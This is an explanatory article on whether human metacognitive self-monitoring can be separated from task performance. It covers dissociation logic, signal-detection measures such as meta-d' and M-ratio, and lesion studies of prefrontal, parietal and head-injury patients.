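# Is metacognition separable from task performance?

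## What would it mean for self-monitoring to be separate from performance?

Metacognition is the capacity to reflect on one's own thinking, for example by judging whether a memory is reliable, whether an answer is right, or whether one has studied enough for an exam. It became a prominent subject in psychology in the 1970s and 1980s. Katyal and Fleming (2024) recount in *The future of metacognition research* that the psychologist John Flavell opened a famous 1979 paper with a classroom observation. Older children who said they had learned something by heart could usually recall all of it, while younger children who said the same usually could not. The relevant part of metacognition here is self-monitoring, which means judging one's own performance, mostly through confidence in each answer.

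Two people could have the same first-order performance, which is accuracy at the task itself, but differ in how well they know when they are wrong. Suppose both take a test in which a faint striped patch appears briefly on a screen. They say whether it leaned left or right, and then whether their confidence in that answer is high or low. After 100 patches, each has 80 right answers and has reported high confidence 60 times. Observer A is right on 90% of the high-confidence answers and 65% of the low-confidence ones. Observer B is right on 80% of both, so B's confidence doesn't help a listener judge which answers are right.

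Real people also differ in this way. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) reviews research showing that when experimenters hold accuracy constant, people still vary in how well their confidence tracks it. The review also reports that self-monitoring generally improves as performance improves, across people and across sessions. An influential model has an "object level" that does the task and a "meta level" that monitors and controls it. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought self-monitoring was paradoxical, since a mind would have to split in two to watch itself. Neither the model nor Comte's argument establishes how separate the two levels are.

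### Three claims in one word

Calling self-monitoring "separable" from performance could mean quite different things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

The weakest claim, which concerns measurement, is that self-monitoring and performance can vary independently, so an experimenter can score each separately. Observers A and B are enough to show this. Someone can accept the claim without taking a view on the mental processes behind either score. A runner's sprint speed and stamina also get separate scores, even though the same heart, lungs and legs produce both.

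A stronger claim is that self-monitoring and performance depend on different mechanisms. Some part of the brain, or of a program, would then help produce the confidence judgement but contribute little or nothing to the answer. Different scores alone cannot establish this, because a single mechanism with noisy confidence reports would also produce them.

The strongest claim is that performance would stay intact if self-monitoring were removed. Distinct mechanisms do not guarantee this. The heart and lungs are distinct organs that fail in different ways, but neither can work for long without the other. The harm from a removal also depends on how long one watches, as a car without a fuel gauge drives normally until it runs out of fuel. The standard confidence experiment leaves little time for such harm to appear. Participants answer, rate their confidence, get no feedback, and move on to an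 unrelated trial. Confidence has almost no opportunity to improve the answers, so losing it could hardly make them worse.

If removing self-monitoring leaves performance intact, then some part of the system served only self-monitoring, and the two can vary independently. But independent variation doesn't show that any part serves only self-monitoring, and the existence of such a part doesn't show that removing self-monitoring would leave performance intact. Most of the laboratory evidence starts from measurements of whether the two vary independently, and the question is how far it supports the two stronger claims.

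### What a dissociation licenses

Neuropsychologists infer mechanisms from dissociations, cases in which brain damage impairs one ability but spares another. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies discusses Hans-Lukas Teuber, who asked in 1955 what would show that damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, affects vision specifically. A patient who can no longer tell things apart by sight, but still can by touch, would not be enough evidence, Teuber realized, because sight might be the more fragile of two skills that rely on the same tissue.

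The psychologist Tim Shallice, whom Davies quotes, gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so a single damaged system with reduced resources can fail on them while still managing common words. Shallice calls this pattern a resource artefact. Nobody concludes from it that the brain has one reading system for common words and another for rare ones.

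When a patient answers well but judges those answers badly, the reason may just be that judging an answer is harder than giving it. A single dissociation of this kind shows that performance on the tested task does not need everything that self-monitoring needs, but it does not show that the two have different mechanisms. It is also the most direct evidence available that performance can continue when self-monitoring is removed, since the patient still does the task with self-monitoring gone or much reduced. That evidence applies only to the task the experimenter chose.

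To learn about mechanisms, Teuber wanted a double dissociation, which adds a second patient with the reverse pattern. The patients HM and KF are a well-known example from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, though he could still repeat six digits in order. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which everything passes through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory, because HM could have lost only the extra machinery that the later stage needs. But KF, after a head injury, could repeat only the first of two digits and yet learned new pairs of words normally. This contradicted the theory, and Davies reports that Shallice, on first hearing of the case, called it theoretically impossible. The two cases led researchers towards a model in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through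 the short-term store for spoken material.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof of this logic, crediting Schmidt and Biafora. Suppose that one underlying process drives two measures, and that neither measure ever falls when the process strengthens. Suppose also that the first measure is higher in condition 2 than in condition 1, while the second is lower. The rise in the first measure means the process must be stronger in condition 2, but the fall in the second means it must be weaker. It cannot be both, so no single process of this kind can produce the pattern.

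A cross-over between patients rules out a single resource: patient A does better than patient B on one task, and B does better than A on the other. It is not enough for A to do better on task I than on task II while B does the opposite. Davies, following Shallice, describes how one system could produce that pattern. Suppose that performance on task I withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient will do better on task I than on task II, and a severely damaged patient may do better on task II than on task I, while doing worse than the first patient on both.

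Even a clean cross-over does not prove that two separate systems exist. The psychologist Nick Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), points out that one person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. This does not mean that people digest the two foods with separate systems, because almost all the machinery is shared, apart from some small chemical differences. Chater's other example involves no specialised parts. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both use the legs and the right hand. Someone who injures the right hand cannot write on the board but can still pick fruit with the left, while someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. The double dissociation arises entirely because each injury leaves a workable back-up for only one of the tasks.

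Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, go further and argue that a single process can mimic double dissociations as well as single ones. That is compatible with the proof above if either the dissociation lacks the cross-over or one of the measures gets worse as the process strengthens. Davies seems right to respond to these objections that no empirical science can deduce its theories from data. A double dissociation shifts support towards theories that explain it well, and a theory with partly separate components often does. Chater's allergy example shows, however, that the separate component may be tiny.

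The cases of HM and KF involved two separate tasks, short-term and long-term memory, but self-monitoring is harder to separate from performance because a confidence judgement is about the answer itself. Someone who answers completely at chance is right only by luck, and Fleming and Lau (2014) observe in *How to measure metacognition* that no amount of introspection could identify the lucky answers. So the reverse pattern, in which performance is ruined and self-monitoring is perfect, cannot occur in raw form. The nearest possible case is a person whose performance has dropped but whose confidence still makes full use of the remaining evidence. Finding such a person requires a measure of confidence that takes performance into account, which is why so much of the field's effort has gone into measurement.

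### From answers and ratings to M-ratio

The measures all use ratings from many individual trials, because asking people for one overall rating does not work. As Katyal and Fleming note, someone with a good memory and accurate insight will rate their memory highly on a questionnaire, but someone with a poor memory and no insight will quite possibly give the same rating.

Performance comes first. Percent correct is a slightly treacherous score, because a person who leans towards answering "right" will lose marks without seeing any worse. Signal detection theory, a model of decisions under noise, gets around this. It assumes that each patch produces an internal response, a single number that varies from trial to trial. For patches that lean left, the numbers follow a bell curve; for patches that lean right, they follow an identical bell curve shifted upwards. The observer answers "right" whenever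 the number exceeds some cut-off. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation, is d' (d-prime). Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the formula:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here H is the share of right-leaning patches that the observer calls "right", F is the share of left-leaning patches that the observer calls "right", and z converts a share into the matching position on a standard bell curve. If A and B each saw 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning patches and made the same number of errors on each kind, H is 0.8, F is 0.2, and d' is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68, for both observers.

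The same logic applies to the ratings, except that the observer sorts answers into correct and incorrect rather than patches into left and right. Researchers call this the type 2 task, and the original discrimination the type 1 task.

| | A: high confidence | A: low confidence | B: high confidence | B: low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (80) | 54 | 26 | 48 | 32 |
| Errors (20) | 6 | 14 | 12 | 8 |

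Two proportions summarise each half of the table:

$$H_2 = \frac{\text{confident correct answers}}{\text{all correct answers}} \qquad F_2 = \frac{\text{confident errors}}{\text{all errors}}$$

For A, the type 2 hit rate H₂ is 54/80, or 0.675, and the type 2 false-alarm rate F₂ is 6/20, or 0.30. For B, both rates are 0.60, so B is as confident when wrong as when right.

With a finer confidence scale, such as 1 to 4, an experimenter can place the cutoff between "low" and "high" at three points, giving three pairs of H₂ and F₂. Plotting H₂ against F₂ for every cutoff gives the type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under this curve, AUROC2, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. With the single cutoff available here, AUROC2 is 0.69 for A and 0.50, or chance, for B.

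AUROC2 measures metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes a person's correct answers from their errors. Metacognitive bias is the tendency to report high or low confidence overall. Suppose a shyer person sees exactly what an ideal version of A sees but says "high" only 30 times. The model predicts that about 29 of those 30 answers will be correct. This person has the same insight as A but is less willing to report high confidence. Older measures mix sensitivity with bias. For example, the correlation between confidence and accuracy, long a common choice, is about 0.31 for A and 0.27 for the shy person.

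Calibration is distinct from sensitivity, though everyday talk about "knowing what you know" tends to conflate the two. A person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches their accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Observer B could be perfectly calibrated by saying "80%" on every trial and still have no idea which answers were wrong. Fleming and Lau describe the opposite case, in which someone is right 60% of the time but reports 90% confidence in each correct answer and 80% in each error. These ratings are far too high, but every correct answer is rated higher than every error.

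Forecasters score both properties at once with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. The score equals a term for how variable the outcomes are, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for assigning different probabilities to answers that differ in accuracy. If A says "90%" for high and "65%" for low, the score is 0.16 + 0 − 0.015 = 0.145. B, at a constant 80%, gets 0.16. Neither is penalized for miscalibration, so the scores differ only by A's credit. That difference is small, which is one reason researchers interested in insight do not use the Brier score to measure it.

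AUROC2 also has a serious flaw as a test of separability. It rises when the task gets easier, even if the person's insight hasn't changed. Answers are less reliable near the boundary between left and right. An easier task puts more of the correct answers far from the boundary and leaves the errors close to it, so confidence better distinguishes correct answers from errors. An ideal observer who reports high confidence on 60% of trials would get an AUROC2 of about 0.61 when d' is 1, and about 0.70 when d' is 1.68. A skilled group would therefore appear to have more insight than an unskilled one even if they differed only in skill. Fleming and Lau apply this point to Kruger and Dunning's well-known finding that the worst performers misjudge themselves the most. Mathematically, poor performance alone should produce a pattern like this, and one-shot self-ratings cannot show whether anything else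 contributes.

The remedy came from Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. In their model, confidence comes from the same internal response as the answer, and the observer reports high confidence when the response lies far enough from the cut-off. Once d' is known, the best possible type 2 curve is known too. For an observer with no preference for either answer, who says "high" whenever the internal response is more than a distance k from the cut-off, the formulas reduce to

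$$H_2 = \frac{1-\Phi(k - d'/2)}{\Phi(d'/2)} \qquad F_2 = \frac{1-\Phi(k + d'/2)}{1-\Phi(d'/2)}$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The numerators are the chances of a confident correct answer and a confident error, and the denominators are the chances of any correct answer and any error. In the worked example that Maniscalco and Lau give, d' is 2 and k is 1, which yields an H₂ of 0.59 and an F₂ of 0.14. Put in d' = 1.68 and choose k so that the observer is confident 60 times, and the ideal comes out at about 54 correct answers and 6 errors. Observer A is as good as the evidence allows, or very nearly.

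Meta-d' comes from running the same formulas backwards. Ignore the answers' real d', look only at the confidence ratings, and find the value of d' that would have produced them if no information had been lost on the way from decision to rating. For A that value is about 1.61. For B it is 0. Dividing by the real d' gives metacognitive efficiency, or M-ratio:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

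A's M-ratio is about 0.96 and B's is 0. A value of 1 means that confidence uses all the evidence behind the choice. Because the M-ratio divides by d', which measures task performance, a person with a low d' can still have an M-ratio of 1. The reverse half of a double dissociation, poor performance with intact metacognition, could take this form.

An M-ratio below 1 gives only limited information about mechanism. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, simulated an observer with a d' of 2 and added random noise to the signal behind the confidence rating but not to the signal behind the decision. The fitted d' stayed at 2 and M-ratio fell to about 64% of the ideal, so the measure detects damage to confidence that leaves the answers unaffected. But Fleming and Lau concede that it cannot distinguish noise in the evidence from an unstable standard for what counts as "high" confidence. A patient who has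 lost access to the evidence and a patient who keeps changing how they use a four-point scale can end up with the same M-ratio. M-ratio can also exceed 1, for instance when a person continues to process the stimulus after answering and realises the mistake. M-ratio is therefore a good way to test whether confidence and performance vary separately, but it doesn't show whether they have different mechanisms or whether a single system could produce both choices and confidence.

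### When equal accuracy is part of the design

A more direct way to deal with differences in performance is to remove them. Many perception experiments do this with a staircase, a procedure that adjusts difficulty trial by trial to hold accuracy at a set level. In the common "two-down one-up" version, the patch gets fainter after two correct answers in a row and stronger after every error. The procedure settles where the probability of two correct answers in a row is 50%, so accuracy p satisfies p² = 0.5, which gives about 71%. A memory experiment can adjust the number of items instead. In *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition*, participants began with two items to remember and got one more after two correct trials in a row, or one fewer after an error.

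Staircases make AUROC2 usable by keeping everyone at the same accuracy, but they also change what counts as evidence of spared performance. Suppose that brain damage has made a patient's vision worse. The staircase raises the contrast until the patient reaches 71% accuracy like everyone else. A report that patients and healthy volunteers "did not differ in accuracy" therefore shows only that the procedure worked as intended, and it would be true even if the patients' sight were badly impaired. The evidence for spared performance is the difficulty level at which each group settled. If the patients needed the same stimulus strength as the volunteers, their performance was spared, at least for that task, but if they needed a stronger stimulus, it was not. A study that does not report these levels has not tested whether performance was spared, which is half of the dissociation.

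A staircase can also distort estimates of metacognitive ability. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) illustrates this with an extreme case. Suppose half the patches are invisible, so people guess between two answers, and half are perfectly clear, so they are always right. Overall accuracy will be 75%, and anyone can give low confidence to the invisible patches and high confidence to the clear ones. They will seem to have excellent metacognition, but they have only noticed which trials were easy. A staircase creates a mild version of this mixture because it varies the difficulty across trials.

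To find out how much this matters, Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people had each completed 500 trials under a staircase. They computed the scores from only the contrast level that each person had seen most often (about 122 trials on average), from that level and its two neighbours (about 320 trials), and from all the trials. The d' hardly changed, but M-ratio was 0.178 higher with all the trials than with the single level, and the other four measures they tried also rose. Using equal numbers of trials for the comparison made little difference. The inflation in M-ratio is about half the drop that added noise caused in Fleming's simulation. It was larger in people whose staircases had varied more, which complicates comparisons between groups. If patients respond more erratically, their staircases will probably vary more, and the extra variation would raise their scores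 and hide part of a real deficit.

### How far the measures can be trusted

For a long time, researchers mostly assumed that M-ratio had the properties they wanted. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) checked this using 17 measures and six large existing datasets on simple perceptual choices. As a crude check of basic validity, Rahnev altered the confidence ratings on a few percent of trials, lowering them by one point where the answer was correct and raising them by one point where it was wrong. This should lower any measure of insight, and it lowered all 17. In one dataset, altering 2% of the trials lowered the average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% lowered it to 0.72.

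The most important test here compared easy and hard versions of the same task. Rahnev expressed the change in each measure as an effect size, the difference in means divided by the spread between people, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Every uncorrected measure rose steeply as the task got easier, by 2.29 for AUROC2 and 2.47 for meta-d'. These effects are so large that a difference in AUROC2 between groups with different accuracy very likely reflects the difference in accuracy. Dividing by d' removes most of the problem, though M-ratio slightly overcorrects, falling on easier tasks with a mean effect of −0.18. Subtracting d' instead, as some studies do, overcorrects more, with a mean effect of −0.58.

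M-ratio is not entirely free of bias either. When Rahnev recoded the ratings so that overall confidence was higher, M-ratio rose slightly, with an effect of 0.27. Damage that only made people less confident could therefore be mistaken for a slight loss of insight. M-ratio also becomes erratic when d', its denominator, approaches zero. Rahnev advises keeping d' above 1, or roughly 69% correct, so the usual staircase target of 71% is only just high enough.

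Metacognition scores can be consistent within a set of trials, but they are much less consistent from one day to the next. When a person's odd and even trials are scored separately, the correlation between the two scores across people averages about 0.86 with 100 trials in each half, but only 0.42 with 50. When the same people were tested on different days, the reliability of M-ratio was 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The day-to-day reliability of d' was 0.84 with 400 trials, and that of average confidence was higher still. These day-to-day figures come from one dataset of 70 people tested on six days, so they could change with more data, though a smaller study of 25 people also found low values. Either people's insight varies considerably from day to day, or M-ratio reflects the session as well as the person.

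A few trials can change an observer's M-ratio a lot. In 100 trials, A made 20 errors, 6 of them with high confidence. If 3 more of those errors had come with high confidence, A's M-ratio would have been about 0.60 instead of 0.96, and A would have seemed to lose 40% of the evidence instead of being nearly ideal.

This limits what single cases can show. HM and KF could each overturn a theory because their deficits were large enough to interpret without statistics. KF, for example, could repeat only one digit. A low M-ratio from one patient in one session cannot overturn a theory in the same way. The same problem makes correlations between people's scores on different tasks hard to interpret. Comparisons within the same person are less affected because they require precision, not a stable ranking of people. Rahnev considers 100 trials per participant enough for them, compared with 400 or more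 for studies of individual differences. Studies of brain damage can rarely test the same people before and after the damage, so they depend on groups of patients, which are usually small.

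## Does prefrontal damage impair confidence judgements and spare performance?

Most lesion research on self-monitoring concerns the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, and especially its anterior part, just behind the forehead. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested seven patients with anterior prefrontal damage who had all had surgery for a tumour, epilepsy or both at least six months earlier. The study also included 11 patients who had had surgery on a temporal lobe for similar reasons, as a control for the general effects of brain surgery, and 19 healthy participants.

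Every participant did two tasks. In the first, two circles of dots appeared side by side for 0.7 seconds, and one always had 50 dots. Participants chose the circle with more dots, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6 on a slider. They did this 200 times, while a two-down one-up staircase adjusted the difference between the circles one dot at a time. In the second task, which had no staircase, participants studied lists of 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then picked the studied word from each of 200 pairs and rated their confidence again.

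| | Anterior prefrontal (7) | Temporal lobe (11) | Healthy (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots: accuracy | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Dots: average difference needed | 3.70 | 3.89 | 3.48 |
| Dots: average confidence | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| Dots: M-ratio | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Words: M-ratio | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| IQ | 96 | 102 | 112 |

The staircase held accuracy on the dots constant, so the evidence for intact perception is the dot difference each group needed, shown in the second row. The prefrontal patients needed a difference of 3.70 dots, slightly more than healthy people and slightly less than the temporal lobe patients. They were about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than healthy people on this measure, but about 1.3 standard deviations worse on M-ratio. Their confidence followed their accuracy less closely from trial to trial, although their average confidence was close to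 normal.

On the dot task, self-monitoring dissociated from performance: the patients' self-monitoring was about half as efficient as normal, while their performance was spared. But their confidence ratings still carried some information about their accuracy (the 95% confidence interval for their average M-ratio runs from 0.28 to 0.64), so the result cannot show how people perform with no self-monitoring at all.

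The patients' normal M-ratio on the word task shows that they understood and could use the rating scale, but their memory may not have been entirely normal. After a minute of study, they picked the right word 70.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for healthy people. After a minute and a half, the scores were 71.7% and 76.0%. These differences were not statistically significant, but a study with seven patients could easily miss a real deficit of that size.

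### How much seven patients can show

M-ratio on the dots differed significantly between the prefrontal patients and healthy people (p = 0.001). The difference between the prefrontal and temporal lobe patients was borderline (p = 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another). Only the second comparison controls for having had brain surgery, so the evidence that prefrontal damage in particular matters is weaker than the evidence that the prefrontal patients had a deficit.

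The individual scores were also noisy. Accuracy of about 65% corresponds to a d' of roughly 0.8, below the level of 1 that Rahnev recommends for M-ratio. Because their analysis used logarithms, Fleming and colleagues also excluded one healthy person whose meta-d' was negative, which raised the healthy average a little. But noise tends to obscure a difference between groups, and one exclusion out of 20 could hardly create a gap of 0.42.

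The prefrontal patients' lower IQ doesn't explain the result very well either. People with lower IQs remembered fewer words and needed larger dot differences, but Fleming and colleagues found no relation between IQ and M-ratio. The temporal lobe patients had similar IQs but a nearly normal M-ratio. The group difference remained after adjusting for IQ, sex and lesion volume, although a sample this small limits what statistical adjustment can rule out.

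It is harder to say which tissue was responsible. The median lesion volume was about 50 cm³ but the mean was 98 cm³, so at least one lesion must have been very large. The damage was mainly on the right, extended into other prefrontal areas, and in several patients reached the white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions. Fleming and colleagues suspect that both lost tissue and lost connections contributed.

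They also suggest that the region might represent confidence explicitly, or might keep a person's standards for "high" and "low" confidence steady. M-ratio cannot distinguish these accounts. The good ratings on the word task are evidence against a general inability to keep a standard steady, but people may have to learn a separate standard for each task.

### The same region removed without a deficit

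Lemaitre, Herbet and colleagues (2018) found no such deficit in ten patients who had lost even more of this region (*Preserved metacognitive ability despite unilateral or bilateral anterior prefrontal resection*). Surgeons had removed the whole right anterior prefrontal cortex from nine of them. The tenth, known as PR, had lost about 200 cm³ of prefrontal tissue from both sides of the brain. According to Science Trends' summary, *Observing Mental Abilities In Patients After A Unilateral Or Bilateral Anterior Prefrontal*, they measured how well confidence matched accuracy, trial by trial, on a perceptual decision task. All the patients scored in the normal range on this and every other test, and all returned to their usual work and social lives.

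Neither the side nor the size of the lesions explains the disagreement. The lesions in Fleming's group were also mainly on the right, and PR's lesion was about twice their average volume.

The normal range may be too wide to rule out a deficit. Among Fleming's healthy participants, M-ratio had a standard deviation of 0.32, so a cutoff two standard deviations below their average would be about 0.24. The typical prefrontal patient in that study, at 0.46, would count as normal. If Lemaitre's measure was about as noisy, PR's normal score is weak evidence that PR hadn't lost some insight. Ten normal scores are stronger evidence. If all ten patients had the deficit that Fleming and colleagues found, and their scores varied as much as in that group, the chance that all ten would fall in the normal range is roughly one in ten. The two studies therefore probably do conflict, though ten patients without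 a detectable deficit are weaker evidence than they first appear.

Lemaitre's team attributes the preserved abilities to the type of tumour. All ten patients had a diffuse low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. As it spreads, other parts of the brain can gradually take over the work of the tissue it invades, so by the time of the operation the patient no longer depends on the tissue that the surgeon removes. A stroke damages the brain too suddenly for this to happen. Science Trends offers some independent support for the explanation, describing similar patients who could still speak after losing Broca's area, a region classically considered essential for producing language.

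Reorganisation does not fully account for Fleming's results, however, because those patients' brains had time to reorganise too. They also had tumours or epilepsy, which can both develop over years, and were on average more than two years past surgery. Perhaps their tumours grew faster, or damage to the white matter cut off regions that would otherwise have taken over. A good test would measure confidence before surgery, within days of it, and again months later. M-ratio should drop after the operation, and perhaps recover, if the removed tissue was still performing its original function, but it should not drop at any point if other regions had already taken over.

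Reorganisation would mean that self-monitoring does not always need a particular patch of tissue in the anterior prefrontal cortex. Self-monitoring could still have its own mechanism, located elsewhere in the brain. But it would be harder to infer a region's function from the effects of damaging it, because a deficit may show only that the brain normally uses that region, or that the damage came too fast for anything else to replace it.

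PR's case also says nothing about whether performance survives without self-monitoring, dramatic as the operation was. PR still had both.

### Predicting what one will recognise

Older work on frontal damage mostly concerned memory and used a different kind of judgement. In a feeling-of-knowing test, people who cannot recall an answer predict whether they would recognise it in a list, and then the experimenter shows them the list. Fleming and Dolan describe a comparison on this test between patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and other patients with amnesia. Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and often involves frontal damage. The Korsakoff's patients recognised as many answers as the others but were worse at predicting which ones. Self-monitoring can therefore differ between groups that perform equally, but since neither group had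 normal memory, the comparison does not show that performance was spared.

Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire (1989) found inaccurate feeling-of-knowing judgements in patients who had frontal lesions but not amnesia. Schnyer and colleagues (2004) linked the problem to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the frontal lobe near the midline. Modirrousta and Fellows (2008) also implicated the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the lobes, and described its role in these judgements as selective. In another 2008 paper, *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, they compared five patients who had damage to the upper part of this inner surface with 19 healthy people, and concluded that the area is necessary for predicting errors quickly.

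These results support a link between frontal damage and poor self-monitoring, but they don't replicate the dot experiment. A prediction about future recognition may draw on different cues from a rating of an answer already given. Fleming and Dolan suggest that predictions depend more on the medial prefrontal cortex, and ratings of past answers more on the lateral prefrontal cortex.

The older results are harder to interpret because the frontal lobes also contribute to memory, and someone with a weaker memory has less to base a prediction on. Pannu and Kaszniak (2005) reviewed this literature in *Metamemory experiments in neurological populations* and found a strong correlation between frontal function and the accuracy of judgements about memory. Judgements were most impaired when frontal problems and poor memory occurred together. The two may impair judgements separately. However, these studies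 came before meta-d' and could not correct for performance in the same way, so some of the apparent loss of insight may have been loss of memory.

### When poor monitoring produces wrong answers

Frontal patients don't always perform normally, and some of their errors seem to come from the monitoring failure. *Metacognition and false recognition* illustrates this with a strategy called the distinctiveness heuristic. Someone who has studied pictures can reject an unfamiliar item by reasoning that they would remember seeing a picture of it. People who have studied plain words have less reason to expect a vivid memory.

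In *Metacognition and false recognition in patients with frontal lobe lesions* (2004), participants studied either pictures or words and then took a test made up only of words. New words came up more than once during the test, so they started to feel familiar and people sometimes mistook them for studied ones. Healthy people made fewer of these mistakes if they had studied pictures. Patients with frontal lesions made about as many in either case, apparently because they were not using the heuristic of rejecting a word when they didn't remember seeing a picture of it.

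Here self-monitoring helps produce the answer. A healthy person checks whether a feeling of familiarity is good enough evidence and changes the response accordingly, so losing that check reduces accuracy. In the dot experiment, people rated their confidence after answering, so the rating could not change the answer. Whether frontal damage spares performance therefore depends partly on whether self-monitoring can affect the answer.

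A follow-up, *Diagnostic retrieval monitoring in patients with frontal lobe lesions* (2007), found that frontal patients could use the heuristic when the test guided them through their decisions, so guidance made up for at least part of what they had lost. It concluded that they needed their frontal lobes to start the strategy unprompted.

### Lower confidence after parietal damage

Damage to the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, can also change confidence without changing accuracy. Simons, Peers and colleagues (2010), in *Dissociation Between Memory Accuracy and Memory Confidence Following Bilateral Parietal Lesions*, tested three patients with damage to both parietal lobes and six with damage to only one. Participants heard 72 trivia sentences, each in a man's or a woman's voice. Later they heard these again, mixed with 72 new ones. They said whether each sentence was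 old and whether a man or a woman had first read it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 9.

The three patients with damage on both sides remembered the speaker's sex as well as healthy people of the same age, but their confidence in those memories was 2.2, 3.7 and 4.3 standard deviations below the healthy average. Their confidence about whether a sentence was old was normal. Two of the three returned for further experiments. With new sentences, one had low confidence and the other didn't, and the difference from healthy people was not significant. With drawings, their average confidence was 0.74 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.92 for healthy people. This difference was significant on one statistical test but not on another.

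This is a dissociation between accuracy and metacognitive bias. It does not establish a loss of metacognitive sensitivity, because Simons and colleagues did not report how well confidence separated correct answers from errors. They suggest that the patients retrieved the right facts without the vividness that normally accompanies them.

Memory was also only partly spared. In earlier work, the two returning patients had described events from their own lives in little specific detail, but had answered specific questions about those events normally. The frontal patients had likewise performed normally on a structured test but not on an open-ended one. Poor monitoring might explain the parietal patients' results, or their damage might have affected free recall in some other way.

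### Looking for the reverse pattern

None of these studies shows the other half of a double dissociation, poor performance with intact self-monitoring. Patients with temporal lobe damage are obvious candidates, because the damage harms memory. Fleming's temporal lobe patients recalled fewer words than healthy people on a standard memory test, and their confidence ratings on the experimental tasks were about as informative as other participants' ratings. But they also recognised words in the experiment about as well as the others did, so their monitoring was intact on that task without their performance being poor.

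*Assessing a Metacognitive Account of Associative Memory Impairments in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* is a little more relevant. It tested memory for pairs of items, which patients with this kind of epilepsy often find difficult. The patients were less confident overall than healthy people, but their confidence varied with the type of pair in much the same way. This may mean that they could still judge their own memory, though a person can notice that one type of pair is harder without knowing which answers are wrong.

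Zortea, de Jou and de Salles (2019), in *Memory monitoring and memory control in chronic stroke patients*, looked for both impaired confidence judgements and spared performance in individual patients. Twenty stroke patients and 20 healthy people studied 20 word pairs. They saw the first word of each pair, predicted whether they would remember the second, and then tried to recall it. Afterwards they restudied half the pairs for as long as they liked, which showed whether they spent more time on the ones they found difficult.

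The groups had similar averages, but individual patients fell outside the normal range. Two had poor monitoring scores with normal memory, three had poor memory scores with normal monitoring, and three had trouble only with using study time. The first two sets of patients appear to form a double dissociation.

There are two reasons to doubt it. First, the two patients with poor monitoring did badly on "absolute accuracy", the gap between a person's average prediction and their average recall. They underestimated how much they would remember, which is again bias, but scored normally on telling memorable pairs from forgettable ones. Second, Zortea and colleagues ran many tests, comparing 20 patients with healthy people on about nine measures, using a 5% cut-off. Even if no patient had a deficit, about nine of those 180 scores should fall below the cut-off by chance, and the paper reports about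 13. Some of the deficits are probably real, but nobody can tell which ones.

*Metacognitive Deficiency in a Perceptual but Not a Memory Task* compared people on methadone treatment for opioid dependence with controls, all without brain lesions. On a visual task with equal accuracy, the methadone group's M-ratio was 0.67 against 1.01, and the contrast they needed was not significantly higher (0.19 against 0.16). On a word task they performed worse, with a d' of 0.92 against 1.19, but on one version of the calculation both groups had an M-ratio of 0.85. This is closer to a double dissociation between monitoring and performance, but because the tasks differ, it doesn't rule out a single resource behind both. It also shows that the pattern in Fleming's patients can appear without a prefrontal lesion.

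### Head injuries

Traumatic brain injury often affects many regions at once, so it is less useful for locating self-monitoring in the brain, but it can still impair self-monitoring without reducing accuracy. When researchers gave a perceptual and a memory task to 27 patients and 28 controls, the patients were as accurate as the controls but had lower metacognitive efficiency on both tasks. In the controls, a brain wave about half a second into the recording window was larger for high-confidence answers than for low-confidence ones. In the patients, it was about the same for both. These results are better evidence of a dissociation than questionnaire results would be, although on any task that used a staircase to adjust difficulty, the patients' performance counts as spared only if they didn't need easier stimuli than the controls.

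Other recent studies report group differences without a comparable dissociation. Chen, Fortier and colleagues (2026), in *Military Mild Traumatic Brain Injury Predicts Greater Negative Metacognitive Bias*, studied 567 American veterans, with and without past concussions. Those with a mild brain injury from military service tended more towards underrating their abilities. The sample is far larger than in any of the lesion studies, but the finding concerns bias in people's overall view of themselves and doesn't show whether they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

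Insight after a head injury is also correlated with how well people manage in daily life. Walsh, Dodd and colleagues (2024) found this correlation in *Metacognitive accuracy predicts self-reported quality of life following traumatic brain injury*, and the review *The neurological implications of metacognition* reports that metacognitive deficits predict patients' functioning better than cognitive test scores do. If poor monitoring causes these patients' difficulties in daily life, normal accuracy in a laboratory overstates how well they still perform. But these correlations could also arise because more severe injuries harm both insight and everyday functioning.

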